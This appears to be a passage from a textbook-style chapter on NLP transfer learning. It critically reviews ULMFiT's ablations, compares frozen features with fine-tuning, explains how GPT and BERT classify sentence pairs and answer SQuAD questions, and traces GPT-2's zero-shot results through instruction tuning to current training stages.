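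Mosbach and colleagues add that there is no clear reason why a classifier should stay good at predicting words. Forgetting matters more when developers want a model to gain a skill and keep its others, and recent research has concentrated on this case. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that low learning rates reduced forgetting, but the number of training steps grew in inverse proportion to the rate. Forgetting almost vanished when the researchers had the model generate text before fine-tuning and then penalised any change in its predictions on that text. This worked less well for small models trained on so much data that they had little spare capacity. Freezing the bottom layers also reduces forgetting, but *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) found it clearly less effective than training again on some of the old data.

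### Which of ULMFiT's techniques mattered

Howard and Ruder tested the classifier stage with and without its various techniques. They held back a tenth of the training data from IMDb, TREC-6 and AG, a set of 120,000 news articles on four topics, and measured the error on this held-out data using only forward language models. The comparisons included "chain-thaw", an older method that trains one layer at a time, and the cosine schedule, another way of lowering the learning rate during training.

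| How the classifier was trained | IMDb | TREC-6 | AG |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 9.93% | 13.36% | 6.81% |
| Last layer only | 6.49% | 16.09% | 8.38% |
| All layers at once | 6.87% | 6.86% | 5.81% |
| All layers, discriminative rates | 5.57% | 6.21% | 5.62% |
| Chain-thaw | 5.39% | 6.71% | 5.90% |
| Gradual unfreezing | 6.37% | 6.86% | 5.81% |
| Gradual unfreezing, discriminative rates | 5.39% | 5.86% | 6.04% |
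| Gradual unfreezing, cosine schedule | 5.70% | 6.38% | 5.29% |
| Gradual unfreezing, slanted triangular schedule | 5.04% | 6.02% | 5.35% |
| All three techniques (ULMFiT) | 5.00% | 5.69% | 5.38% |

On IMDb, the full method's error rate was more than a quarter lower than that of plain fine-tuning. The results on TREC-6 and AG are less clear. Training only the last layer was worse than starting from scratch on both datasets. The TREC-6 validation set has only about 550 questions, so each accounts for 0.18 percentage points, and the full method beat plain fine-tuning by six or seven questions. On AG, two other combinations did slightly better than the full method.

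The table gives little support for gradual unfreezing on its own. It matched plain fine-tuning exactly on TREC-6 and AG and was half a point better on IMDb. The largest and most consistent improvement came from adding the slanted triangular schedule to it. Adding discriminative rates to both reduced errors by about one review on IMDb and two questions on TREC-6, but gave slightly worse results on AG. Howard and Ruder did not report the schedule without gradual unfreezing, so we can't tell from their results whether unfreezing was needed.

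The test of discriminative rates also changed the overall learning rate. Runs with them used 0.01 for the last layer, while most of the other runs used 0.001 throughout. The next two layers down, at 0.0038 and 0.0015, also trained faster than under plain fine-tuning. That is an odd way to show the value of protecting lower layers, and some of the gain may come from a better overall rate.

Later results are similar. *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026) applied the rule unchanged to six image networks and compared it with a single rate for all layers. The rule did better on two of the six at a base rate of 0.01 and on five at 0.1. It behaved much like a moderate cut in the overall rate, which helps most when the rate is too high. Results for gradual unfreezing are also mixed. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) tested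 it on a large encoder-decoder. On every task, it scored slightly lower than training all the weights, including 79.17 against 80.88 on SQuAD. It saved some time, and a more careful schedule might have closed the gap. Some developers still use it for stability. *MOSS-Speech* (2025) describes adapting a 32-layer text model to speech by unfreezing one more layer every 5,000 steps.

Howard and Ruder's own table doesn't support their conclusion that ULMFiT is "the only universal method", meaning the only one to do excellently on all three data sets. Gradual unfreezing with the slanted schedule was within 0.35 points of the full method on every data set and ahead of it on one. Howard and Ruder had also tuned their settings on IMDb, which favours the full method there. In the final tests, ULMFiT's lead over earlier systems on TREC-6 was not statistically significant, and *Low Resource Text Classification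 with ULMFit and Backtranslation* (2019) got somewhat worse results on IMDb when rerunning the published code. The results suggest that careful fine-tuning beat both careless fine-tuning and training from scratch on three classification tasks, and that several careful recipes were about equally good. Howard and Ruder thought that question answering and inference might need new methods.

### Frozen features or fine-tuning

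Training a single new layer is the weakest way to use frozen features, so the poor results from training only the last layer don't show that frozen features are a bad idea in general. ELMo's task networks were much larger. *To Tune or Not to Tune?* (Peters, Ruder and Smith, 2019) compared the two approaches directly; Peters had worked on ELMo and Ruder on ULMFiT. For recognising names in news text, a small head on frozen ELMo features scored 91.9 on the development set, and adding an LSTM layer below that head raised the score to 95.5. Fine-tuning ELMo with the small head scored 95.1, and gradual unfreezing raised that to 95.5. A larger head made the fine-tuned version slightly worse. Frozen features therefore need many new weights, while fine-tuning works best with few.

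Fine-tuning ELMo was difficult at first. The best fine-tuned versions used discriminative learning rates and the slanted triangular schedule, and in some cases gradual unfreezing. Even these versions scored lower than frozen features on all five tasks that compare two sentences. On MultiNLI, an inference dataset drawn from several kinds of writing, frozen features scored 79.6% and fine-tuning 76.4%.

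Peters, Ruder and Smith suggest that an LSTM has trouble relating each word of one sentence to each word of another. The fine-tuned version needed an added attention layer between the two sentences. Without it, the model's score for judging sentence similarity, measured by correlation with human ratings, fell from 80.2 to 38.5. The three researchers also suggest, more broadly, that fine-tuning works best when the pre-training task resembles the downstream one. Their experiments don't fully separate the two explanations.

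More recent work suggests that frozen features can come close to fine-tuning if the classifier uses enough of the model's layers. Uddin, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?*, tested RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, on 11 classification tasks with 512 labelled examples each. A linear classifier on the last layer averaged 87.2%, against 93.2% for fine-tuning. A linear classifier on the top 12 layers, with each text wrapped in 16 different prompts, averaged 92.5%. On six further tasks not used to design the method, this setup scored 2.8 points below fine-tuning. A more elaborate classifier on the frozen layers closed that gap, but required running the encoder 17 times for every prediction.

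## Adapting Transformers: GPT and BERT

ELMo needed a new network for every task, and ULMFiT needed a careful fine-tuning schedule. GPT and BERT, both from 2018, needed neither. Each is a pre-trained Transformer. To adapt it to a task, a developer adds one small layer and trains all the weights together at a single low learning rate. GPT is a decoder from OpenAI, and BERT is an encoder from Google. BERT has two versions (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2019). BERT-base matches GPT in size, and BERT-large has twice as many layers.

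### A sentence pair to follow

Natural language inference is a good task for comparing GPT and BERT because the model has to relate two texts, a premise and a hypothesis. It picks one of three labels for each pair. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) defines the label as entailment if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if neither holds.

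The example here comes from SNLI, a dataset built from photo captions and introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). Crowd workers saw a caption and were asked to write one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. In one pair, the premise is "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and the hypothesis is "Some men are playing a sport". All five people who labelled this pair chose entailment. To get it right, a model has to connect "soccer" with "sport" and "males" with "men".

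The photos also make it clearer when two sentences contradict each other. A report of a boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts a report of a boat sinking in the Atlantic only if both are about the same boat. Because both sentences in an SNLI pair describe one scene, workers could usually assume that they referred to the same objects and events.

### From raw text to a label in GPT

In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained GPT on BooksCorpus, a collection of more than 7,000 unpublished books, which contain long stretches of continuous text. ELMo's training corpus was about the same size, but its sentences were shuffled, so a model could not learn from it how one sentence relates to the next.

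The network has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and represents every token as 768 numbers. Its pre-training objective is the usual language-modelling sum, except that each prediction can draw on at most k earlier tokens:

L₁(U) = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

U denotes the training text and Θ all the weights. GPT was trained on sequences of 512 tokens. After 100 passes through the books, its per-token perplexity on them was 18.4.

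To classify the soccer pair, a developer turns it into a single sequence made of a start token, the premise, a delimiter token, the hypothesis and an end token. Counting each word as one token and ignoring punctuation, that makes 16 tokens. GPT adds a vector for each token's position to the vector for the token itself and passes the results through the 12 layers. Because GPT is a decoder, "sport" can draw on "soccer" but "soccer" cannot draw on "sport". Only the end token can draw on the entire pair, so its vector from the last layer, h, goes into the new layer:

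P(y | x₁, …, x_m) = softmax(h W_y)

Here x₁ to x_m are the input tokens, y is the label, and W_y is a grid of 768 by 3 weights that start at random values. Suppose the three scores come out as 3.1 for entailment, 0.4 for neutral and −1.2 for contradiction. Softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.93, 0.06 and 0.01, and GPT's answer is entailment. Fine-tuning maximises the sum of the log probabilities of the correct labels over the labelled data set C:

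L₂(C) = Σ log P(y | x₁, …, x_m)

Besides W_y, the only new weights are the vectors for the start, delimiter and end tokens, which did not occur in pre-training.

Like Howard and Ruder, Radford and colleagues wanted to avoid building a separate network for each task, so they rewrote the input instead. The order of two sentences shouldn't matter when judging whether they mean the same thing, but a left-to-right model treats the two orders differently. GPT therefore processes both orders separately, adds the two final vectors and passes the sum to the new layer.

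For a multiple-choice question, GPT processes one sequence per answer, each containing the background text, the question, a delimiter and that answer. In one sample that OpenAI published with GPT, a man broke his toe, and the question is whether the cause was a hole in his sock or a hammer he dropped on his foot. GPT processes one sequence ending with the sock and another ending with the hammer. The new layer gives each sequence a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

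### Predicting words during fine-tuning

Radford and colleagues also kept some language modelling in the fine-tuning stage. Their combined objective was

L₃(C) = L₂(C) + λL₁(C), with λ = 0.5.

L₁ is now an auxiliary loss computed on the text of the labelled examples, so GPT learns to label the soccer pair and predict its words at the same time. The GPT paper reported that this improved results on new examples and made training converge faster, but its own comparison, on eight tasks from GLUE, a 2018 collection of English language-understanding tests, gives the claim little support. The table below also includes training set sizes from Devlin and colleagues.

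| Task | Training examples | With auxiliary loss | Without | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (three-way inference) | 392,000 | 81.8 | 81.1 | +0.7 |
| QQP (are two questions the same?) | 363,000 | 70.3 | 69.8 | +0.5 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 108,000 | 88.1 | 86.9 | +1.2 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 67,000 | 91.3 | 92.0 | −0.7 |
| CoLA (is a sentence acceptable English?) | 8,500 | 45.4 | 47.9 | −2.5 |
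| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | 5,700 | 82.0 | 83.2 | −1.2 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 3,500 | 82.3 | 84.9 | −2.6 |
| RTE (two-way inference) | 2,500 | 56.0 | 54.4 | +1.6 |
| Average | | 74.7 | 75.0 | −0.3 |

Radford and colleagues concluded that the auxiliary language-modeling loss helps on larger data sets and not on smaller ones. That fits seven of the eight tasks, but RTE has the smallest training set and gained the most. The results could equally mean that the loss helps with inference, since all three inference tasks improved. The paper reports no spread between repeated runs, so some of these differences may be chance. The table does not show whether the loss sped up convergence.

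BERT's fine-tuning uses only the task's own loss. Developers usually make the same choice in instruction tuning, where they fine-tune a language model on examples of requests and good responses but train it to predict only the responses. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) tested five models and found that giving the words of the request a low to moderate weight in the loss worked better.

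### BERT's two pre-training tasks

Devlin and colleagues thought GPT's left-to-right restriction could seriously hurt performance on tasks such as question answering, where a word's role may depend on what comes after it. They replaced next-token prediction with masked language modelling so that each token could draw on context from both sides in every layer.

For each training sequence, the procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random. It replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a special mask token and 10% with a random token from the vocabulary, and it leaves the last 10% unchanged. In a sequence of 200 tokens, it picks 30, of which on average 24 become masks, three become random tokens and three stay as they were. The model has to predict the original token at all 30 positions, and the loss ignores the other 170:

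L = −Σ_{m ∈ M} log P(x_m | X̃)

M is the set of chosen positions, x_m is the original token at position m, and X̃ is the altered text. In Devlin and colleagues' example, the last word of "my dog is hairy" is usually replaced by a mask, sometimes replaced by "apple" and sometimes left as "hairy", but the target is always "hairy".

BERT uses the 80/10/10 rule because the mask token never appears in fine-tuning. A network trained only on masks would not be trained to produce a good vector at the position of an ordinary word. With the mixture, any ordinary word could be one the model has to predict or a wrong one it has to correct, so it needs a vector that reflects the context at every position. The unchanged tokens push the prediction towards the word that is actually there. The random tokens make up only 1.5% of the text, which seems too few to do damage.

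Devlin and colleagues tested the rule against several alternatives, and it mattered less than the argument suggests. Using masks alone gave 84.3% on MNLI after fine-tuning, against 84.2% for the mixture. For recognising names in news text, masks alone cost half a point after fine-tuning (94.9 against 95.4) and 0.9 points with frozen features (94.0 against 94.9). The larger loss with frozen features makes sense, because only fine-tuning can adjust the weights to correct a mismatch between the two stages. They also describe using random tokens alone as much worse, but on MNLI the difference was only 0.6 points.

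It isn't settled whether BERT's 15% masking rate is the best choice. In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) tried rates from 20% to 50% on models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters. No single rate was best, though larger models tended to do better with higher rates.

BERT's second pre-training task is next-sentence prediction. Each training sequence contains two spans of text, A and B, totaling up to 512 tokens. Half of the time B is the text that follows A in the source, and half of the time it comes from a random place in the collection. The model has to predict which. If A is about a man going to the store, B might be about him buying milk or about penguins. Devlin and colleagues added the task because inference and question answering depend on how two texts relate, which word prediction does not directly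 teach. BERT reached 97–98% accuracy, but the task is probably easy, since a random passage will usually be about something else.

The total pre-training loss is the sum of the average losses on the two tasks.

### The same pair in BERT

BERT's input starts with a classification token, CLS, and has a separator token, SEP, after each sentence. The soccer pair again makes a sequence of 16 tokens, made up of CLS, the premise, SEP, the hypothesis and another SEP. The input vector for each token is the sum of three vectors, one for the token, one for its position, and one that marks it as part of sentence A or sentence B. BERT learns all of these vectors in pre-training, including those for CLS and SEP, whereas GPT's marker tokens are new at the start of fine-tuning.

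In each of BERT's 12 layers, every token can attend to all 16 tokens in the input. "Soccer" can attend to "sport" and vice versa. CLS, the first token, can attend to both sentences, so BERT can use the output at that position as its summary of the pair. In a decoder, the first token could attend only to itself.

BERT's head works like GPT's, with a grid of new weights W, but it reads the last layer's vector for CLS, which Devlin and colleagues call C:

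P(y | x) = softmax(C Wᵀ)

W again has 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights, roughly one for every 48,000 of the about 110 million pre-trained ones. Most of the pre-trained weights are in the 12 layers and the token vectors. Each layer has four attention grids of 768 by 768 weights, for the queries, keys, values and output, and two feed-forward grids of 768 by 3,072. That is about 7.1 million weights per layer, or 85 million in all 12. The vectors for a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens add 23 million.

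Training only the head on top of the vector C would not work well. Devlin and colleagues warn that C is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning, because pre-training used it only for next-sentence prediction. Fine-tuning on labelled pairs changes the layers below the head so that C contains the information the head uses.

For multiple-choice questions, BERT scores one sequence per answer, as GPT does, with a single new vector of 768 weights. For tagging tasks such as finding names, the head classifies each word's final vector instead of C.

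Devlin and colleagues kept BERT-base close to GPT, but the two systems still differ in several ways besides the direction of attention.

| | GPT | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| Type of Transformer | Decoder | Encoder |
| Pre-training text | Books, 800 million words | The same books and 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia |
| Pre-training task | Next token | Hidden tokens and next sentence |
| Words per training step | 32,000 | 128,000 |
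| Vector for classification | Last token | First token |
| Learning rate for fine-tuning | The same for most tasks | Chosen for each task |

BERT-base scored higher than GPT on every GLUE task that Devlin and colleagues reported, but comparing the two complete systems can't show how much of the difference came from the encoder.

### Finding an answer in a passage

In some question-answering data sets, including SQuAD, the answer is always a stretch of text from the passage. A classifier with a fixed set of labels doesn't fit this task, because the possible answers differ for every passage. BERT's head for it is two new vectors of 768 weights each, S for the start of the answer and E for the end.

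The input has the question in the position of sentence A and the passage in the position of sentence B. BERT computes a final vector Tᵢ for each token i. The probability that the answer starts at token i is

Pᵢ = exp(S · Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S · Tⱼ)

and the formula for the end is the same with E in place of S. The score of a span from token i to token j is S · Tᵢ + E · Tⱼ, and BERT answers with the highest-scoring span in which j is not before i. During fine-tuning, the objective is the sum of the log probabilities of the correct start and the correct end.

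Suppose a model must answer "When did the match begin?" from the passage "The match began at noon in Leeds". If its start scores are 3.0 for "noon", 1.0 for "at", 0.5 for "Leeds" and very low for everything else, "noon" has a probability of about 0.82 of being the start. If the end scores are 4.0 for "noon" and 2.0 for "Leeds", the span "noon" scores 3.0 + 4.0 = 7.0, while "at noon" and "noon in Leeds" both score 5.0.

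A later version of SQuAD includes questions with no answer in the passage. Devlin and colleagues handled these without adding weights by treating "no answer" as a span that starts and ends at the CLS token. BERT gives an answer only if its best real span outscores the CLS span by more than a threshold, which they set on held-out data.

### Settings and cost

The fine-tuning settings are short enough to list.

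| | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Examples per step | 32 | 16 or 32 |
| Passes through the data | 3 in most cases | 2 to 4 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0000625 in most cases | 0.00002 to 0.00005 |
| Peak learning rate in pre-training | 0.00025 | 0.0001 |

Devlin and colleagues suggest trying all the combinations and keeping the one with the best score on held-out examples. The choice mattered much less for data sets with more than 100,000 examples than for small ones. On small data sets, fine-tuning BERT-large sometimes failed, so they ran it several times from the same pre-trained weights, changing the data order and the random head each time, and kept the best run. Mosbach and colleagues traced these failures to vanishing gradients.

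Neither system used ULMFiT's gradual unfreezing or separate learning rates for each layer. OpenAI expected more intricate techniques like these to improve GPT substantially. BERT improved on GPT's results with fine-tuning that was about as simple, which is further evidence that Transformers do not need ULMFiT's techniques.

Pre-training takes nearly all the computation. Pre-training GPT took a month on eight graphics processors, or 0.96 petaflop-days by OpenAI's estimate, which is nearly a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second. BERT-base took four days on four Cloud TPUs, Google's rented machine-learning processors, or 384 processor-hours. BERT-large took four days on 16 of them. Devlin and colleagues saved time by using sequences of only 128 tokens for the first 90% of training, because the computation in self-attention grows with the square of the sequence length.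 Starting from the pre-trained weights, anyone could reproduce any result in the BERT paper in at most an hour on one Cloud TPU, or a few hours on a graphics processor. Both groups released their pre-trained models, so most users did not have to do the pre-training themselves.

### When frozen features are enough

Fine-tuning produces a separate copy of the network for every task, each with its own 110 million weights. With frozen features, a developer can run BERT over the data once, store the vectors, and then try many small networks on them with little computation. Devlin and colleagues compared the two approaches on recognising names in news text, using F1, which combines the share of the names that a system finds with the share of its answers that are right. For the frozen version, they fed BERT-base's vectors into a new two-layer bidirectional LSTM followed by a classifier.

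| Method (BERT-base) | F1 on development data |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 96.4 |
| Frozen: last four layers, joined end to end | 96.1 |
| Frozen: weighted sum of the last four layers | 95.9 |
| Frozen: second-to-last layer | 95.6 |
| Frozen: weighted sum of all 12 layers | 95.5 |
| Frozen: last layer | 94.9 |
| Frozen: input vectors only | 91.0 |

The best frozen version of BERT scored only 0.3 points below the fine-tuned one, though it was chosen from six by their scores on the same data. The choice of layer mattered more than whether the model was frozen or fine-tuned. Using only the last layer worked worse than using only the one below it, perhaps because the last layer is closest to the pre-training task.

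In *To Tune or Not to Tune?*, Peters, Ruder and Smith compared fine-tuning with freezing on seven tasks. Fine-tuning mostly did worse than freezing for ELMo, but they found nearly the opposite for BERT-base. The frozen versions of both models fed a learned mixture of all the layers into a large new network, while the fine-tuned versions of BERT added only an output layer.

| Task | BERT frozen | BERT fine-tuned | Gain from fine-tuning BERT | Gain from fine-tuning ELMo |
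|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in news text | 92.2 | 92.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 93.0 | 93.5 | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 84.6 | 84.6 | 0.0 | −3.2 |
| Inference (SICK-E) | 84.8 | 85.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Similarity (SICK-R) | 86.4 | 88.7 | +2.3 | −2.8 |
| Similarity (STS-B) | 82.9 | 87.1 | +4.2 | −0.4 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 78.1 | 84.8 | +6.7 | −1.3 |

Peters, Ruder and Smith attribute BERT's large gains on similarity and paraphrase tasks to those tasks' resemblance to next-sentence prediction. The architecture may also matter, as it may have for ELMo. In one of their experiments, running frozen BERT on the two sentences separately instead of together lowered accuracy on SICK-E from 85.5% to 81.2%, and lowered results on two of the other three tasks by one or two points. When BERT processes two sentences together, its vectors therefore contain information about how they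 relate even before fine-tuning.

Data set size is another possible explanation. Fine-tuning made no difference on MNLI, with 392,000 examples, and the most difference on MRPC, with about 3,500. A large new network on top of frozen features starts from random weights and is hard to train on a few thousand examples. Peters, Ruder and Smith did not test this, and the small gain on name recognition shows that size can't be the full explanation. They did check whether the kind of text mattered, by training on five genres of MNLI separately. Fine-tuning was 0.2 to 1.1 points behind frozen features on four of them and 0.4 ahead on fiction, and the gaps had no clear relation to how much the genre's vocabulary differed from that of BERT's training text.

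Frozen features with a very small head do much worse than fine-tuning on some tasks. Uddin and colleagues tested a linear classifier on the last layer, and it scored 87.9% on SST-2. Fine-tuning scored 94.2%, and low-rank updates, which keep the original weights fixed and train a small correction to them, scored 94.3%. On sorting BBC news articles, the linear classifier nearly matched fine-tuning, with 97.4% against 97.7%.

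Dervishi, Videau and LeCun (2026), in *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders*, found a larger gap across all of GLUE. They trained a modern version of BERT with 239 million weights, averaged its last-layer vectors over each text and fitted a linear classifier. The average score was 67.4, compared with 86.4 after fine-tuning. Using vectors from the layer three below the last raised the frozen score to 70.2. A version with 1.21 billion weights scored lower, at 64.6, even though larger models predicted hidden words better.

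Dervishi and colleagues suspect that BERT's upper layers specialise in reconstructing particular tokens, at the expense of more general information about the text. They tested this with CrossBERT, a modified BERT in which the encoder processes only the visible tokens and a small separate network predicts the hidden ones from the encoder's output. With the encoder frozen, CrossBERT scored 73.8, more than six points higher than BERT. After fine-tuning, the two were almost equal, at 86.6 and 86.4. Fine-tuning can evidently correct many of the flaws in a pre-trained model's last layers, so a high score after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the pre-trained vectors were good.

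## Using language models without fine-tuning: GPT-2 and later practice

ELMo, ULMFiT, GPT and BERT all relied on labelled examples to learn each task. A language model can do some tasks without them, because the probabilities it assigns to words can be used to choose an answer. OpenAI's researchers tried this with GPT in 2018 as a side experiment, then made it the main focus of their work on the next model, GPT-2.

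### Reading answers from GPT's probabilities

To classify the review "entirely predictable and lacks energy" without fine-tuning, OpenAI's researchers added the word "very" to the end and compared the probabilities GPT gave to "positive" and "negative" as the next word. They chose whichever word was more probable, even if both probabilities were tiny. For example, 0.0002 for "positive" and 0.0009 for "negative" would make the review negative. OpenAI reported about 80% accuracy with this method on the SST-2 sentiment task, against 91.3% after fine-tuning.

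For multiple-choice questions about a passage, the researchers picked the answer whose tokens had the highest average log probability after the passage and the question. They used an average because a sum would put longer answers at a disadvantage. To judge whether a sentence was acceptable English, they computed the same average for the sentence and checked whether it was above a threshold. For sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, they replaced the pronoun with each candidate noun and chose the noun that made the rest of the sentence more probable.

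The scores were mostly far below those of the best trained systems, and on the passage questions GPT scored below a simple baseline that slides a window over the text. But GPT's scores rose steadily during pre-training, while a network with random weights did no better than chance, so the skill came from pre-training and not from the tricks. OpenAI suggested that this partly explains why pre-training helps fine-tuning, which is plausible, although the trials can't show how much of the benefit it accounts for.

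### GPT-2 and tasks written as text

In 2019, Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* and dropped the fine-tuning stage. They were worried that training on one data set for one task produces narrow systems that break when the data or the task changes slightly. Training on many tasks might help, but the two most ambitious attempts had used 10 and 17 pairs of data set and objective. If each pair counts as one training example, and a system needs hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise, people would have to build an impractical number of data sets.

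An ordinary classifier estimates p(output | input). A general system has to estimate p(output | input, task), because the same input might need to be translated or summarised. The task can be given as text. Before GPT-2, researchers had trained one model on labelled examples written as sequences such as "translate to french", followed by an English text and its French version. Google's T5 later used text to specify every task too, but it was still fine-tuned on labelled data.

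Radford and colleagues pointed out that web pages already contain such sequences. One page in their training data quotes a man named Burr, who hates the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum". A model has to translate "perfume" into French to predict "parfum" there.

They therefore wanted a collection of text as large and varied as possible. Existing scrapes of the whole web contained too much unintelligible material, so they collected the pages behind 45 million links that users had posted on Reddit and that had a score of at least three from other users. The resulting dataset, WebText, has slightly over 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text. It leaves out Wikipedia, which many test sets draw on.

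Radford and colleagues trained models of four sizes and called the largest GPT-2. All four are decoders, like GPT, but with twice its context (1,024 tokens). Their byte-based vocabulary lets them assign a probability to any string.

| Weights | Layers | Numbers per token vector | Earlier model of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 12 | 768 | GPT |
| 345 million | 24 | 1,024 | BERT-large |
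| 762 million | 36 | 1,280 | |
| 1,542 million | 48 | 1,600 | |

### Why predicting everything might be enough

Radford and colleagues supported the idea with a short theoretical argument. Take a text s₁, …, s_N that contains a demonstration of a task, and let O be the positions of the output, such as the French half of a translation. Language modelling minimises a loss over every position, and supervised training minimises it over the output only:

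L_all = −Σₙ log q(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁), for all n from 1 to N

L_task = −Σₙ log q(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁), for n in O

Here q is the model's probability. The second sum is made up of some of the terms in the first. On average over the training text, each term is smallest when q equals the true probability of the next token. A model whose probabilities are all correct therefore minimises every term, including those in O. Radford and colleagues conclude that a model with the lowest possible loss on all the text would also have the lowest possible loss on the task.

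The argument is correct, but it applies only at the optimum. A real model has limited capacity and training time, and it can do well on the first sum while doing badly on a small part of it. French makes up about 10 megabytes of WebText, or one part in 4,000. Suppose training reduced the loss on every French token by 1, which means making the right token 2.7 times as probable. The average loss over WebText would fall by only about 0.00025, and reducing the loss on every English token by that amount would lower the average about as much. Radford and colleagues called the setting "slightly toy". In preliminary experiments, large enough models did learn several tasks this way, though much more slowly than with explicit supervision. GPT-2 had not reached the optimum, since its perplexity on held-out WebText was still improving with more training.

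The argument also covers only tasks that the corpus demonstrates. Even a perfect language model of WebText would give the answer most likely to follow a question on a web page, so it would be wrong whenever most pages are wrong.

### GPT-2's uneven results

GPT-2 did best on language modelling itself. Without training on any of the data sets, it beat the best earlier results on seven out of eight. On LAMBADA, where the task is to guess the last word of a passage from at least 50 tokens of context, it lowered the best perplexity from 99.8 to 8.6. The exception was a billion-word benchmark with shuffled sentences, where its perplexity was 42.2 and the record was 21.8.

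The other tasks needed a prompt, and the table shows how Radford and colleagues wrote it. F1 here measures the overlap between the model's answer and a human one. ROUGE and BLEU measure overlap in a similar way for summaries and translations. All three scores run from 0 to 100.

| Task | Prompt | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | Passage, earlier questions and answers, then "A:" | 55 F1 | Humans 89, with a BERT system close behind |
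| Summaries of news articles | Article, then "TL;DR:" | 21.4 ROUGE | Three random sentences 21.0; the first three sentences 31.6 |
| English to French | Example pairs, then a sentence and "=" | 5 BLEU | Word-by-word substitution slightly better |
| French to English | The same, reversed | 11.5 BLEU | Best system trained without paired translations 33.5 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | Example questions and answers, then a question | 4.1% correct | Systems that search documents 30–50% |

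The strongest of these results is on CoQA, where GPT-2 matched or beat three of the four baseline systems, which had trained on more than 127,000 questions with answers. But when Radford and colleagues looked at GPT-2's answers, they found that it often used crude rules, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage.

GPT-2's summaries were barely better than random sentences from the article. They tended to cover the end of the article and got details wrong, such as the number of cars in a crash. Still, removing "TL;DR:" from the prompt lowered the score by 6.4 points, so it did affect what GPT-2 wrote.

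GPT-2 was right on 63.1% of the 1% of factual questions where it was most confident. One of its confident errors was naming California as the largest US state by land area. Radford tried 100 of the questions himself under the same conditions and got 14 right. The smallest of the four models did no better than the 1% scored by a baseline that always gives the most common answer for each type of question. The improvement with size was probably more important than any single score, because it suggested that a larger model would do better still.

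Radford and colleagues also checked how much of the test data occurred in WebText. They wrote that, for practical purposes, "the zero-shot performance of GPT-2 is still far from use-able".

### Examples in the prompt, then instructions

In its announcement of GPT-2, OpenAI defined "zero-shot" as not training the model on any data specific to the task. By that definition, all the results above are zero-shot. But the prompts for translation and factual questions included worked examples, which most researchers would now call few-shot. The distinction became standard in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3, a decoder with 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI tested it with an instruction alone (zero-shot), with one example (one-shot) and with several (few-shot), and the examples often improved the results greatly. The examples change the vectors the model computes but not its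 weights, so their effect ends with the prompt.

Examples in the prompt help less reliably with newer models. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without them. Examples raised its F1 from 91.8 to 94.4 on SST-2, but barely changed it on IMDB reviews (96.45 to 96.48) and lowered it on AG News topics (91.4 to 90.6). They also make every request longer, and users pay by the token. On IMDB, the average input grew from 367 tokens to 682.

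A more basic problem is that a base model such as GPT-3 continues text. Given a question, it may well produce a list of further questions, since web pages contain such lists. Instruction tuning deals with this by fine-tuning the model on many requests paired with good responses. Google's FLAN (2021) used dozens of existing NLP data sets rewritten as instructions and tested the model on kinds of task it had not trained on. OpenAI trained InstructGPT (2022) on responses written by people, then trained it further using human rankings of its own answers. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the full GPT-3.

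Instruction tuning brought fine-tuning back, but instead of producing a classifier for one task, as GPT's fine-tuning did, it produces one model that takes any request. Its users write prompts instead of collecting labels.

### How developers train models now

*Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about large language models, divides building and using a model into six stages: data preparation, model preparation, training, alignment, inference and evaluation. Most of what people used to call fine-tuning now falls under alignment. A typical large model of 2025 or 2026 goes through most of the following steps.

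1. Pre-training. The developer trains a decoder to predict the next token, as for GPT.
2. Intermediate training, often called mid-training. The objective stays the same, but the text is a smaller selection, such as mathematics, code or long documents.
3. Supervised fine-tuning. This is instruction tuning on requests with good responses.
4. Reinforcement learning. The model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the better ones more probable.

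Developers of encoders also use intermediate training, which resembles ULMFiT's second stage. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers based on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT. Their developers first pre-trained it further on parliamentary debates in 30 European languages, then fine-tuned it on 13,000 sentences labelled for sentiment or about 30,000 speeches labelled by topic. Intermediate training can also reduce the computation needed to develop a model for a new language. *Beyond IceBERT* (2026) reports that continuing to train a multilingual model on Icelandic text took about 8% of the computation used to train an earlier Icelandic encoder from scratch.

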